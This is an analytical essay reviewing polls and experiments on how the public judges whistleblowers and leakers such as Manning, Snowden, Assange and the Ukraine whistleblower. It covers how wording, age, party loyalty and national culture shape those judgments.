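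On August 21 and 22, 2013, two pollsters asked whether Manning's 35-year sentence was fair. In HuffPost's poll of adults, more people thought it too long (27%) than too short (18%). Rasmussen Reports' *51% Believe Manning Should Have to Serve Entire Sentence* (2013) found the reverse among likely voters, with more wanting a more severe sentence (32%) than a less severe one (19%).

The polls ran on the same dates, so events cannot explain the reversal. Rasmussen's wording might explain it, because the question said Manning was sentenced for "stealing" classified information (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2013). Age might also explain it, since likely voters are older on average than all adults, and older people were harsher on Manning.

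HuffPost also found that more people thought Manning's sentence was too long than approved of the leak, so at least 6% objected to the sentence without approving of the leak.

In January 2017, 33% supported Obama's decision to release Manning and 47% opposed it, according to YouGov's *Only Democrats tend to support Obama's decision*. Views of Manning had differed little by party in 2013, but this decision by a Democratic president divided people along party lines, with 78% of Republicans opposed.

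After Manning's release in May, Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Don't Agree With Decision to Free Manning* found that 24% of likely voters viewed her favorably and 53% unfavorably. The question in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2017) introduced her as "a transgender person who now goes by the name Chelsea Manning". Some respondents may have been expressing an opinion about transgender people, so the 53% is a poor measure of how many disliked her because of the leak.

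#### WikiLeaks and Julian Assange

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, published Manning's documents but never belonged to the organizations they came from, so he is not a whistleblower by Near and Miceli's definition. Polls also showed support for prosecuting him. In Rasmussen Reports' *46% Want to Prosecute WikiLeaker Julian Assange* (2018), 24% opposed it and 30% were undecided. YouGov found 36% in favor in April 2019.

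Many people did not know enough to have a firm view. By 2022, 45% of Morning Consult's 2,211 respondents had never heard of Assange, and 25% had never heard of WikiLeaks. Even during Manning's trial, only 33% of HuffPost's respondents said they had heard a lot about it. People who barely remember a case may base their answers mostly on the pollster's description of it.

### Younger and older Americans

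Younger people were more favorable to both leakers on every question. Each cell of the table shows the figure for the favorable answer first, then the figure for the unfavorable one.

| Question | Youngest group | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks served or harmed the public interest (Pew Research Center, December 2010) | 39–40% | 24–65% |
| Snowden's leak served or harmed the public interest (Pew Research Center, June 2013) | 60–34% | 36–53% |
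| Snowden is a whistle-blower or a traitor (Quinnipiac University, June–July 2013) | 68–23% | 48–39% |
| Snowden is a whistle-blower or a traitor (Quinnipiac University, July 2013) | 64–22% | 45–43% |
| Favorable or unfavorable view of WikiLeaks (Morning Consult, September 2022) | 25–14% | 16–41% |

The youngest group is 18–29 in every row except the last, where it is 18–34. The 2010 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Most young Americans say Snowden has served the public interest*, which also found that the gap remained in January 2014, when 57% of people under 30 said Snowden's leaks had served the public interest.

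Wording affected older people's answers as well. In a Pew poll, most people aged 65 and over said the leak harmed the public interest, but in a Quinnipiac poll a few weeks later, more people in that age group called Snowden a whistle-blower than a traitor. Some of them probably thought he was a whistle-blower who had done harm.

Young people were also less likely than older people to want Snowden prosecuted, but they did not clearly oppose it. In June 2013, 44% of Pew's respondents under 30 wanted to prosecute him and 50% did not. By January 2014 they were evenly split, at 42% each. On Manning, 32% of people under 30 approved of the leak, 28% disapproved and 41% were undecided. They differed from older people mainly in that far fewer disapproved.

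Opinions about the surveillance itself explain little of the gap. Pew found in 2014 that 59% of people under 30 disapproved of the programs, compared with about half of those aged 50 and over. In Quinnipiac's July poll, 47% of the youngest voters and 52% of the oldest supported the phone program.

Broader views about security may explain more. When Quinnipiac asked whether anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, 58% of the youngest voters said yes, compared with 32% of the oldest. People who worry about government power are probably quicker to believe that a leaker had a good reason. Young people might also feel less loyalty to institutions, but these polls did not measure that.

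Morning Consult's 2022 results suggest that the young adults of 2010 did not turn against WikiLeaks as they aged. Among people aged 35 to 44, who were in their twenties or early thirties when WikiLeaks published Manning's documents, 31% had a favorable view of it and 15% an unfavorable one. This suggests that sympathy for leakers differs between generations rather than declining with age. The evidence is weak, however, because WikiLeaks had also published Democratic Party emails in 2016, and nobody followed the same individuals over time.

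### What experiments show about labels

Experiments that randomly assign the wording avoid the differences in date, sample and question order that make the polls hard to compare.

*Judging the actions of "whistle-blowers" versus "leakers"* reports three studies of this kind. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a scenario that called them either a "whistle-blower" or a "leaker". Those who read "whistle-blower" rated their own actions as more moral and said they would be more likely to speak out. In the second, participants who read about an employee exposing misconduct saw the employee as more concerned with morality and the group when the text used the word "whistle-blower".

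The third study used the same two labels for Snowden and found the same pattern. This is the most surprising result, because one word in a short text changed what participants thought of his motives, even though many of them must already have had an opinion of him.

In the second and third studies, perceptions of the person's motives statistically linked the label to how much punishment the person was judged to deserve. This result fits Brotzeller and colleagues' account of how motives affect judgment, but it has the same weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned the label, not the motive.

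These comparisons cannot show whether "whistle-blower" improves someone's image or "leaker" damages it. A third group could provide a baseline by reading that Snowden "gave documents to journalists", with no label. The experiments also leave out "snitch" and "informant". "Snitch" would probably do more damage than "leaker" because it suggests that the person betrayed friends. People may associate "informant" with police work and payment.

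Descriptions of the organization's conduct can also affect opinion. In July 2013, Pew Research Center (2013) asked 2,002 adults whether they would favor a government data collection program, and randomly varied how it described the program. Mentioning court approval substantially affected responses, as did mentioning the fight against terrorism. The experiment was not about Snowden, but people told that he exposed a court-approved program may well think less of him than people told that the program was illegal.

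### Which word the news uses

In TIME's *The Edward Snowden Name Game* (2013), the linguist Ben Zimmer explains that blowing the whistle originally meant stopping something, as a referee does. By the 1930s, "whistle-blower" had come to mean something like "snitch". In the 1970s the activist Ralph Nader wanted a respectable word for employees who reported fraud or negligence, and Zimmer thinks he saw "whistle-blower" as easier to rehabilitate than alternatives such as "rat", "fink", "squealer" and "informer".

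Journalists mostly avoided calling Snowden a whistleblower. In July 2013, TIME searched a news database and found 514 uses of "whistle-blower Edward Snowden" in total, and as many uses of "leaker Edward Snowden" from the previous five days alone. The search counted only those exact phrases, so it missed articles that described him in other ways, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

One reason was caution. Many journalists follow the style rules of the Associated Press, a news agency. In its guidance *Whistle-blower or leaker?*, Tom Kent defined a whistle-blower as "a person who exposes wrongdoing". He wrote that it was "hotly contested" whether Snowden and Manning had exposed wrongdoing, so reporters could quote other people calling them whistle-blowers but should not use the word themselves. Kent preferred "leakers", or a plain description of what they had done.

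Ordinary people do not seem to apply such a strict definition. In Quinnipiac's July poll, 51% supported the phone program and 55% called Snowden a whistle-blower, so at least 6% did both. These respondents may have used the word for someone who acted on principle, whether or not he exposed any wrongdoing. That would fit Heumann and colleagues' finding that people were less likely to call an employee a whistleblower if self-interest was involved.

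Other organizations distinguish leakers from whistleblowers by the source's behavior. The Government Accountability Project, as quoted in the Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project*, describes a leaker as an anonymous source who discloses unauthorized information about an employer. By that definition, Snowden stopped being a leaker when he revealed his name. The definition doesn't depend on whether the information exposes wrongdoing, so an anonymous source who reveals a crime could be both a leaker and a whistleblower.

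An article from the American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal group, objects that people in power use "leaker" to imply that a disclosure was wrong and possibly criminal. It argues that Reality Winner, who shared a classified report on Russian cyberattacks related to the 2016 election, was a whistleblower. The labeling experiments support part of this objection, because they show that people think worse of someone's motives when that person is called a "leaker" instead of a "whistle-blower." These results cast doubt on TIME's description of "leaker" as fairly neutral.

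The Associated Press's caution has a similar drawback. Kent writes that it may take time to establish whether someone is a whistle-blower, and that the answer may depend partly on "how public opinion eventually develops". But calling someone a leaker in the meantime may make the public less likely to conclude that he is a whistle-blower. Kent also suggests describing what the person did, which would avoid much of this problem.

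## Party loyalty and politically charged disclosures

In 2013, 59% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted the government to prosecute Edward Snowden. The surveillance he exposed had started under a Republican president and continued under a Democratic one, so neither party had much to gain from defending or attacking him. In 2019, a US intelligence official complained that President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Republicans and Democrats soon took opposite views of the complaint.

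Partisan motivated reasoning means judging evidence or people by whether they help or hurt one's own party. It can affect opinions of a whistleblower only if the disclosure helps one party at the other's expense and people notice. Left-wing or right-wing values, by contrast, can matter even when no party has anything at stake, as in the laboratory game by Butler and colleagues.

Parties do not always support whistleblowers whose disclosures suit them. Common Dreams' *The Ukraine Whistleblowers and the Rise of Partisan Whistleblowing* (2019), an opinion essay, points out that Reality Winner had no advocates in Congress, although her leak about Russian interference in the 2016 election was awkward for Trump. One likely reason is that she gave a classified document to the press, while the 2019 Ukraine whistleblower used an official channel. Politicians can defend someone who followed procedure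 without seeming to approve of leaks.

### The Ukraine whistleblower

The whistleblower, who was not Alexander Vindman, took the complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general. This was a report to authorities, the route that hardly affected people's opinion of Dr Bauer. According to PBS NewsHour, Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee that the whistleblower "did the right thing". The public did not know the whistleblower's identity, so most people could not judge the person by rank, gender or personality.

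YouGov (2019) asked 1,500 US adult citizens about the whistleblower between September 28 and October 1. 41% had a favorable opinion, 31% had an unfavorable one and 28% did not know. Respondents also ticked the words they would use to describe the whistleblower and the words they would "definitely not use":

| Word | Would use | Would definitely not use | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorable | 34% | 20% | 46% |
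| Patriot | 32% | 18% | 50% |
| Hero | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Dishonest | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| Traitor | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| Partisan | 19% | 12% | 69% |

According to YouGov's summary of the poll, 36% of Republicans would use the word "traitor", nearly twice the share among all adults. Most Republicans did not choose the word, though some may have agreed with it without ticking it, since respondents could leave any word blank. Ipsos (2019) instead asked whether the whistleblower was "a Patriot or a Traitor", a two-way choice like Quinnipiac's question about Snowden.

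The government had put an unclassified version of the complaint online, but 59% of YouGov's respondents had not read any of it. They presumably relied on news reports and politicians, which makes it easier for party loyalty to shape opinion.

Michigan Public (2019) reported that three-quarters of Americans polled in late September, including a majority of Republicans, wanted the whistleblower to testify before Congress. This does not mean that they approved of the complaint, because someone who thinks an accuser is lying may be especially keen to see him questioned.

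People were more divided over whether to protect the whistleblower's identity. Marist Poll's *Impeachment, Trump, and Trust in Institutions, Oct 2019* (2019) found that 59% of adults and 34% of Republicans wanted to protect it, while 38% of adults wanted to reveal it. The overall split had barely changed in Marist Poll's *Impeachment & the 2020 Election, Nov 2019* (2019), with 56% for protecting it and 39% for revealing it. But Connecticut Public (2019) reported that 78% of Republicans now wanted to reveal it, while 83% of Democrats wanted to protect it.

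At most 22% of Republicans favored protecting the whistleblower's identity in November, at least 12 points fewer than in October. Part of the fall may be chance, because each poll included only a few hundred Republicans, but the first impeachment hearings took place between the polls and may have hardened opinion. Those who wanted the whistleblower named did not necessarily consider the person a traitor, since some people believe that anyone accused of wrongdoing should be able to confront the accuser.

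### When disagreement counts as bias

These polls show that the parties disagreed, but people can disagree without being biased. Suppose an email comes to light that is four times as likely to exist if a mayor took a bribe as if he did not. A supporter who thought there was a 20% chance that he had taken a bribe should raise it to 50%. An opponent who started at 80% should raise it to 94%. They are still far apart, although both have updated correctly. The supporter would be biased if he dismissed the email as a forgery but would have accepted the same email about a mayor from the other party.

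Researchers test for partisan bias by giving people information that is identical except for which side it favors. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu et al., 2018) describes a well-known study by Cohen (2003), in which Democrats and Republicans read about the same welfare policy. Both groups liked it better when they were told their own party supported it.

*Partisan Bias in Responses to Sexual Misconduct Allegations Against Male Politicians* (Clarke, Klas and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond to an insider's accusation. Participants read a news story in which a junior staffer complained to the party that a congressman had touched her inappropriately. The researchers changed only the congressman's party, then asked participants questions such as how accurate they thought the staffer's account was.

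In the first study, with 341 people, Williams's party made no significant difference to whether Democrats or Republicans believed the staffer's accusation against Williams. In the second, with 602, Republicans found the accusation more legitimate when Williams was a Democrat, while Democrats showed no such bias. Strong Republicans were no more biased than weak ones, which is surprising if the bias comes from people's attachment to their party. In both studies, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to believe the staffer, whichever party Williams belonged to.

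The polls that prompted this research found much larger gaps. In May 2020, 55% of Republicans but only 14% of Democrats considered a sexual assault allegation against Joe Biden credible, while 14% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats considered the allegations against Trump credible. The allegations differed in number and in the evidence for them. People also already had strong opinions of both men, but none of the fictional Doug Williams. Experiments with invented politicians probably understate how much party affects opinion in famous cases.

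Only one of these experiments was explicitly about a whistleblower scandal. In *Same Scandal, Different Standards* (*Mass Communication and Society*), Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy (2021) varied the target of the accusation, the news outlet and how openly the editors explained their decisions. The 591 participants' views on which details journalists should reveal depended partly on how their ideology related to the outlet and the target. This suggests that what people consider fair to publish may depend on whom the story hurts, much as Republicans and Democrats disagreed about naming the Ukraine whistleblower.

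Duncan and colleagues found that the editor's explanation affected how much detail people wanted, but the outlet and the target had no overall effect. This evidence is shaky because it comes from only 239 participants who passed the checks on whether they had noticed what the researchers varied. The experiment also measured standards for journalism rather than opinions of the whistleblower.

### Whether both sides are equally biased

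*Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* found that conservatives trusted whistleblowers more than official sources, while liberals trusted official sources more. This preliminary result may reflect conservatives' distrust of officials more than any fondness for whistleblowers. Still, it makes it less plausible that conservatives are consistently hostile to whistleblowers, as their tendency to value loyalty more might suggest.

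Liberals and conservatives showed about the same bias toward their own side in a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, which combined 51 American experiments with over 18,000 participants. Each experiment compared reactions to closely matched information. The average bias, expressed as a correlation, was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives. Party or ideology clearly affected people's evaluations, but the overall correlation of .245 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in them.

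Some psychologists expect conservatives to be more biased than liberals because research associates conservatism with dogmatism, less openness to new experiences and greater loyalty to one's group. Ditto and colleagues accept that these traits could plausibly produce more bias, but argue that liberals defend their own moral commitments just as keenly. They suggest that either side may appear more biased on a particular topic, but that the difference should disappear when researchers average over many topics.

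This could explain the results for Doug Williams. Many Democrats are committed to taking accusations of sexual misconduct seriously, so a Democrat who doubted the staffer would have been going against a principle common in their own party. A story about a whistleblower who exposed misuse of party funds might bias supporters of both parties equally. Clarke and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which supporters of both major parties took corruption allegations less seriously when their own party was involved.

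The meta-analysis is not conclusive. Most of the original researchers wanted to document bias in general, not to compare left and right, so they may have picked topics and materials that provoke both sides about equally. Ditto and colleagues found 48 suitable articles but could not get the data they needed for ten of them. Their last search was in December 2016, before Trump took office, and party loyalty may work differently among Republicans now.

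A deeper objection is that the experiments may not measure bias. Someone can reasonably suspect that a study is flawed if it contradicts everything else they have read. Liberals and conservatives could therefore react equally strongly to unwelcome evidence even if one side had much better grounds for its beliefs. Ditto and colleagues reduced this problem by including only studies that asked people to evaluate the information itself, but they acknowledge that reasonable suspicion of this kind is very hard to rule out completely.

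The meta-analysis is still the best evidence on the general question, and it makes large differences between the sides unlikely in the period it covers. But it doesn't show who was biased about the Ukraine whistleblower. Democrats had as much reason to welcome that complaint as Republicans had to reject it, so the 83% of Democrats who wanted to protect the whistleblower may have included some who would have demanded that a whistleblower who accused Obama be named.

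### Critics from the leader's own party

If people distrust accusations that help the other party, they might listen to a critic from their own. Filindra and Harbridge-Yong tested this in three online experiments with 1,379, 1,752 and 760 people for their Northwestern University working paper, *How Do Partisans Navigate Elite Intra-group Dissent?* (2020).

In the first and third experiments, a governor issued a legal but self-serving pardon to a party insider who had broken campaign finance laws. In the second, he ordered an investigation into the private lives and finances of judges who had ruled against him. Participants either learned that he belonged to their own party or read about a state premier in Australia. The leader of his party in the state assembly then either defended or criticized him. The third experiment included only Republicans, and some of them read about Trump, whom Senate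 leader Mitch McConnell either defended or criticized.

The table shows how warmly participants felt about each politician, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Leader, before any response | Leader, after defense | Leader, after criticism | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pardon, governor (first experiment) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judges, governor (second experiment) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
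| Pardon, governor (third experiment) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Pardon, Trump (third experiment) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Filindra and Harbridge-Yong conclude that criticism from within the party does little to restrain leaders and often makes people rally around them. Criticism hurt the governor only when he had attacked the judges, and even then it did not significantly reduce his support in a primary election.

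The pardon results are odd. Criticism nearly doubled the ratings of both the governor and the Australian premier, to whom participants had no loyalty. McConnell's defense seems to have made Republicans like Trump less. Participants considered criticism much more appropriate than defense in every version, yet they felt no warmer toward the critic in the pardon cases.

All of this would make sense if someone had accidentally swapped the leader's and responder's ratings in the first and third experiments. The governor's rating would then have stayed at about 0.32 and Trump's at 0.66 whatever the other politician said, and critics would have been more popular than defenders. This is only a guess from the averages. The researchers report similar patterns in pilot tests, though the same mistake could have affected them too.

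On either reading, criticism did not make people feel less warmly toward the leader who issued the pardon. If the ratings are correct as reported, the critic gained from speaking out only when the leader had done something very serious. If the ratings were swapped, critics gained every time, and a politician considering speaking out would have less to fear from ordinary party supporters.

In Wellman and colleagues' terms, these critics were closer to moral objectors than to whistleblowers, because participants already knew what the leader had done. Whistleblowers also rarely have the standing of a party leader. An unknown aide might be easier to dismiss, but she could provide new evidence.

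Such an aide would first have to be willing to come forward. In *Whistleblowing in Political Parties*, Dawson (2025) asked 1,053 Swedish politicians whether they would report misconduct in their own party, after reminding some of the importance of fairness and others of the importance of loyalty. Dawson's experiment had a control group, unlike the 2013 essay experiments. The fairness reminder made politicians more willing to report, but the loyalty reminder made no difference, perhaps because they were already thinking about loyalty to the party.

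The party's response to the misconduct affected willingness to report outside the party more than the fairness reminder did. Dawson also notes that a politician who exposes her party has unusually few alternatives, since a rival party is unlikely to offer her a similar position. A loyal member may still have a reason to report a colleague who might later cause a bigger scandal, because doing so can protect the party. This resembles the "larger loyalty" that Waytz and colleagues proposed, except that the loyalty is to the party rather than to society.

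### When the evidence is hard to dispute

Party supporters sometimes turn against their own side. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied Partygate, a British scandal over gatherings in government buildings during the COVID-19 pandemic. A video about the scandal came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, so Onishi could compare answers from before and after.

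After the video, even supporters of the governing Conservative Party thought less of the government's handling of the pandemic, viewed the party less favorably, and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Independents reacted the same way. Supporters of the opposing party hardly changed their answers, probably because their opinion of the government was already low.

Onishi argues that party supporters have little room for motivated reasoning when the evidence of severe misconduct is strong and it is clear which party is responsible. The study did not vary these conditions separately, so it cannot show that both are necessary. The timing of the release only approximates random assignment, since people who answered the survey later may have differed from those who answered earlier.

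The two conditions help explain why Filindra and Harbridge-Yong found so little effect. Their participants knew exactly what the governor had done, but a legal pardon may not have seemed severe, and the critic added no evidence. British voters learned something new from the video, and they could easily resent the misconduct because everyone had lived under the same restrictions. The researchers also measured different things in different countries, so the studies do not directly contradict each other.

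The Ukraine case met only part of the standard. The White House released a memo about the call, so people no longer had to rely on the whistleblower's word for much of what was said. But in Marist's October poll, 52% of Republicans considered it acceptable for a president to ask a foreign leader to help investigate a political rival. Proof of what the complaint alleged would not convince these people that Trump had done something seriously wrong, because they did not object to the conduct itself. Clear evidence is therefore most useful to a whistleblower when Republicans and Democrats already agree that the conduct would be wrong.

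### Judging the whistleblower and judging the accused

Republicans could defend Trump without thinking badly of the whistleblower. They could deny the facts, as many did. YouGov found that only 10% of Republicans believed Trump had offered military aid in return for an investigation of the Bidens, compared with 81% of Democrats. They could also accept the facts but consider them harmless, or wrong but not serious enough for impeachment. In Marist's October poll, 40% of Republicans called such a request unacceptable and 93% opposed impeaching Trump, so at least 33% held both views.

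People can also condemn a whistleblower whose claims they believe. A Democrat might accept that an aide exposed real corruption in a Democratic governor's office but think she did it to help the Republicans win the next election. Brotzeller and colleagues would call that motive competitive. His judgment is biased if he would have praised an aide who exposed the same corruption in a Republican governor's office.

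The available studies mostly concern the accused. Onishi measured opinions of the government, not of anyone who had exposed it. Clarke and colleagues asked about the staffer's accusation, and a Republican who doubted it may have thought she was lying or mistaken. Filindra and Harbridge-Yong measured opinions of the critic separately, but he was a politician, and they did not compare critics of the two parties.

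No published experiment seems to vary the accused's party and separately measure whether participants believe the accusation and how they judge the whistleblower's character. Researchers could tell every participant that an independent investigation had confirmed the accusation. If Republicans still thought worse of a whistleblower who had exposed a Republican than of one who had exposed a Democrat, doubt about the facts could not explain the difference.

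The same experiment could vary the whistleblower's own party. A Republican who exposes a Republican is hard to accuse of working for the Democrats, so people should have less reason to suspect her motives. But she is also the whistleblower other Republicans are most likely to see as disloyal, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

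## Differences between countries

On October 23, 2013, the polling company Angus Reid asked 1,010 Americans, 2,007 Britons and 1,519 Canadians to choose between two descriptions of Edward Snowden. The Huffington Post (2013) reports that the options were "something of a hero who should be commended" for revealing surveillance that threatened people's privacy, and "more of a traitor who should be condemned" for threatening western intelligence operations. The share choosing "hero" was 51% among Americans, 60% among Britons and 67% among Canadians.

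The American figure is close to the 55% who chose "whistle-blower" in Quinnipiac's two-way question that summer. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 16-point gap between Americans and Canadians, and so is wording, since everyone answered the same question.

### Culture or whose secrets

A simple explanation for the gap is that Snowden broke a promise to the US government. Canadians could be glad to learn about the surveillance without feeling that he had betrayed their country. Culture is a less likely explanation, because most people in all three countries speak English and researchers usually classify all three as individualist.

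The word "traitor" may have widened the gap. Canadians who disapproved of the leak might still have thought that only an American can betray America, and the only other answer was "hero".

Opinions about surveillance don't explain why countries viewed Snowden differently. The Canadian edition of The Huffington Post (2013) reports that 60% of both Americans and Canadians called mass electronic surveillance unacceptable, yet they differed over Snowden. Britons viewed him more favorably than Americans did, although only 52% of Britons objected to the surveillance.

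Snowden's documents also exposed British surveillance. If people judge a leaker more harshly for revealing their own country's secrets, British opinion of him should fall between American and Canadian opinion, as it did. Six days after the poll, reports came out that Canadian diplomatic offices had housed eavesdropping operations for the United States. Repeating the poll in November could have tested whether Canadians liked Snowden less once he had embarrassed their own government.

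Opinion differed more within Canada than between Canada and the United States. Among left-wing New Democrat voters, 78% called Snowden a hero, compared with 52% of Conservative voters, who were about as favorable as the average American. In Britain, 54% of Conservative voters called him a traitor. Conservatives governed both countries, so these voters may have been defending their government, their views on security, or both. American Republicans and Democrats were almost evenly split over him.

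Russians had no secrets of their own at stake, and their government had just given Snowden asylum. *The Majority of Russians Believe Snowden Is a Hero* (Sulima, 2013) describes an August 2013 poll in which 52% thought he wanted to open the world's eyes to the truth. The question was about his motive, so the percentage is not comparable with Angus Reid's.

### Whistleblowers in general

The University of Greenwich commissioned a survey of 2,000 British adults in October 2012, led by the whistleblowing researcher Wim Vandekerckhove. Of those surveyed, 81% said that whistleblowers who expose serious wrongdoing deserve support, even when they have to disclose inside information to do it, and only 6% wanted to punish them.

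British respondents were much more favorable here than they were to Snowden a year later, probably because the question took serious wrongdoing for granted.

Only 47% thought that British society generally accepted speaking up about serious wrongdoing. The university compares this with the 81% and concludes that people think society is less supportive than it should be. But someone can oppose punishing a whistleblower without finding her conduct acceptable. A fairer comparison is with the 71% who personally found it acceptable to reveal wrongdoing by the people in charge of an organization. The gap is still 24 points, so many whistleblowers may expect more disapproval than they would get.

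Acceptance fell to 58% when the wrongdoer was a relative or friend, as the fairness-loyalty tradeoff would predict.

Most respondents (88%) would allow whistleblowers to use the media or the internet: 10% as a first option in any situation, 34% when there were specific reasons, and 44% only as a last resort. These answers suggest that much of the penalty for going to a newspaper is for going there first, a question the experiments on Dr Bauer left open.

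An Australian survey in May 2012 used the same questions and produced similar findings, according to the university. Britain and Australia have much in common, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of culture. A newer British survey, Protect's *The public and whistleblowing* (2021), focused on whether workers felt safe to speak up and knew their legal rights, so it is a poor guide to whether approval has changed.

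### Routes that students preferred in three countries

Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues (2008), in *Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*, compared 284 students in South Korea, 230 in Turkey and 245 in the United Kingdom. The students read about a man who discovers by chance that his company's sales department has evaded tax. They then rated several ways of reporting it from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve):

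| | South Korea | Turkey | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the organization | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| Outside the organization | 2.53 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| Under his own name | 2.66 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Anonymously | 3.23 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| Through official channels | 3.64 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Informally, to someone he trusts | 3.50 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

Students in all three countries preferred internal reports to external ones, by 1.59 points among British students, 0.96 in South Korea and 0.84 in Turkey. "Outside the organization" covered telling the authorities as well as informing the public, so it is unclear from these ratings whether students objected to both or mainly to publicity.

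Park and colleagues also conclude that all three groups preferred anonymous reports and official channels, but the evidence for this is weaker. South Koreans clearly preferred anonymity, and the British clearly preferred official channels. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the other preferences were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers chose students partly to make the three groups similar, but 58% of the British students were under 20, compared with 3% of the South Koreans. Probably few of the students had spent long in an organization whose exposure in the press would upset them. The answers are also 20 years old, and all concern a single case of tax evasion.

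### Collectivism

People in collectivist cultures put more weight on their group's goals. Researchers often expect them to disapprove of whistleblowing because it disrupts group harmony. On the psychologist Geert Hofstede's widely used measure, South Korea is highly collectivist, the United Kingdom highly individualist, and Turkey somewhere in between.

South Koreans were the least approving of internal reports, as this theory predicts. But the British were the least approving of reports made outside the organization, which the theory predicts would bother collectivists most.

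Park and colleagues also measured each student's own values, which is better than assuming that everyone shares the national culture. They distinguished four orientations. People high in horizontal individualism are self-reliant and see others as equals, while those high in vertical individualism want to outdo others. Horizontal collectivism stresses common goals among equals, and vertical collectivism stresses duty to the group and respect for its hierarchy.

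None of the four was significantly related to approval of external reports across the whole sample. Students who scored higher on horizontal collectivism were slightly more favorable to internal reports. The relationships also differed by country. In Turkey, horizontal collectivism was associated with less approval of external reports, but in South Korea it was associated with more.

One reason for these weak results may be that the questionnaire measured culture badly. The researchers dropped 14 of its 24 items for statistical reasons, and the three that remained for vertical collectivism all concerned family, such as a duty to care for relatives. People who would sacrifice a great deal for their parents may not feel the same way about their employer. British students scored only slightly lower on this scale (3.43) than South Koreans (3.57) and Turks (3.60), and Turks scored highest on horizontal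 individualism.

Nationality predicted attitudes better than these values did, but, judging by the published statistics, it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in approval of internal or external reports. Two British students could therefore easily disagree more than the average Briton and the average South Korean do.

Park and colleagues suggest that laws, labor markets and the economy may explain some national differences. They cite research on Japanese executives, who typically build their careers inside one company and so have more to lose if it rejects them. People in that position could stay silent even if they privately admire whistleblowers, and their silence could look like group loyalty.

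### Reporting corruption in Europe

The best data across many countries come from Eurobarometer, the European Union's public opinion surveys. According to Anti-Corruption Portal's *Eurobarometer 2026* (2026), 5% of EU citizens said they had experienced or witnessed corruption in the past 12 months, and 21% of those had reported it. There is no clear trend, as the reporting rate was 18% in 2017 and, according to the European Commission, 15% among people who had experienced corruption in the 2022 survey.

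In Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia, which have applied to join the EU, 26% of people had encountered corruption, but only 15% of those people had reported it. People in these countries were about as likely as people in the EU to know where to report corruption (46% and 45%), so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain their lower reporting rate.

Comparing reporting rates between individual countries is much riskier. In the 2017 survey, only 1% of Finns said they had encountered corruption, which would be about ten people in a typical national sample of 1,000.

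Transparency International's *Global Corruption Barometer EU* (2021) surveyed over 40,000 people in all 27 member countries. Almost a third thought corruption was getting worse, and another 44% thought it was staying the same. These answers measure views of corruption rather than of whistleblowers, and someone who believes corruption is growing may still despise an employee who reports it.

A Eurobarometer question comes closer to measuring whether people see reporting as betrayal. Respondents can choose up to three reasons why people might decide not to report corruption, including "No one wants to betray anyone". In Eurobarometer's *Citizen's Attitudes towards Corruption in the EU in 2024* (2024), 20% chose this reason, while 43% said corruption was difficult to prove.

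### A history of informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited ordinary people to spy on neighbors and colleagues. Similar systems existed across communist Europe. A common explanation for hostility to whistleblowers in these countries is that reporting someone to the authorities reminds people of those informers.

If so, people in formerly communist countries should be more likely to say that nobody wants to betray anyone. Eurobarometer's *Corruption* (2017) gives the answers for each of the 28 countries then in the EU. The table shows simple averages. Germany is grouped with the other countries because most Germans never lived under the Stasi.

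| Reason for not reporting corruption | 11 formerly communist countries | 17 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| No one wants to betray anyone | 18% | 19% |
| People who report get into trouble with the authorities | 24% | 19% |
| It is pointless because nobody will face punishment | 36% | 33% |

Respondents in the formerly communist countries were no more likely than others in the EU to answer betrayal. Poland and Estonia were above average at 26%, but Romania was at 13% and Bulgaria had the lowest figure in the EU, at 4%. Denmark had the highest, at 33%.

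Collectivism does not explain these figures either. In Denmark, Sweden and Belgium, which researchers usually consider individualist, at least 25% gave this answer, compared with 9% in Portugal, which they usually consider more collectivist. Nor does individualism explain the figures, since only 13% gave this answer in individualist Britain.

Reporting rates could support the informer explanation. In the same survey, only 8% of those who had encountered corruption in the 13 newer member countries reported it, compared with 23% in the 15 older ones. All but two of the newer members are formerly communist. However, people in the newer member countries were only slightly more likely to mention trouble with the authorities or to say that nobody reports corruption anyway. If the communist past still discourages reporting, these answers suggest that it does so more through fear and resignation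 than through contempt for informers.

Informers were also common outside the communist bloc. Portugal's dictatorship relied on them until 1974, and German occupiers used them in Denmark during the Second World War, yet these two countries are near opposite ends of the list. The explanation is difficult to refute because people can cite some episode in almost every country's past to support it.

Memories of a secret police might even help some whistleblowers. Unlike Stasi informers, who reported on citizens to the state, Snowden told the public about state surveillance. *Differing Perceptions on Edward Snowden, the NSA and Data Protection*, an essay from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes a growing tendency in Germany to portray him as a hero. It adds that most Germans welcome state intervention in daily life more than Americans do, but not intervention by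 intelligence agencies. A German might therefore admire Snowden but look down on a clerk who reports a colleague to the tax office.

### Words, scales and trust

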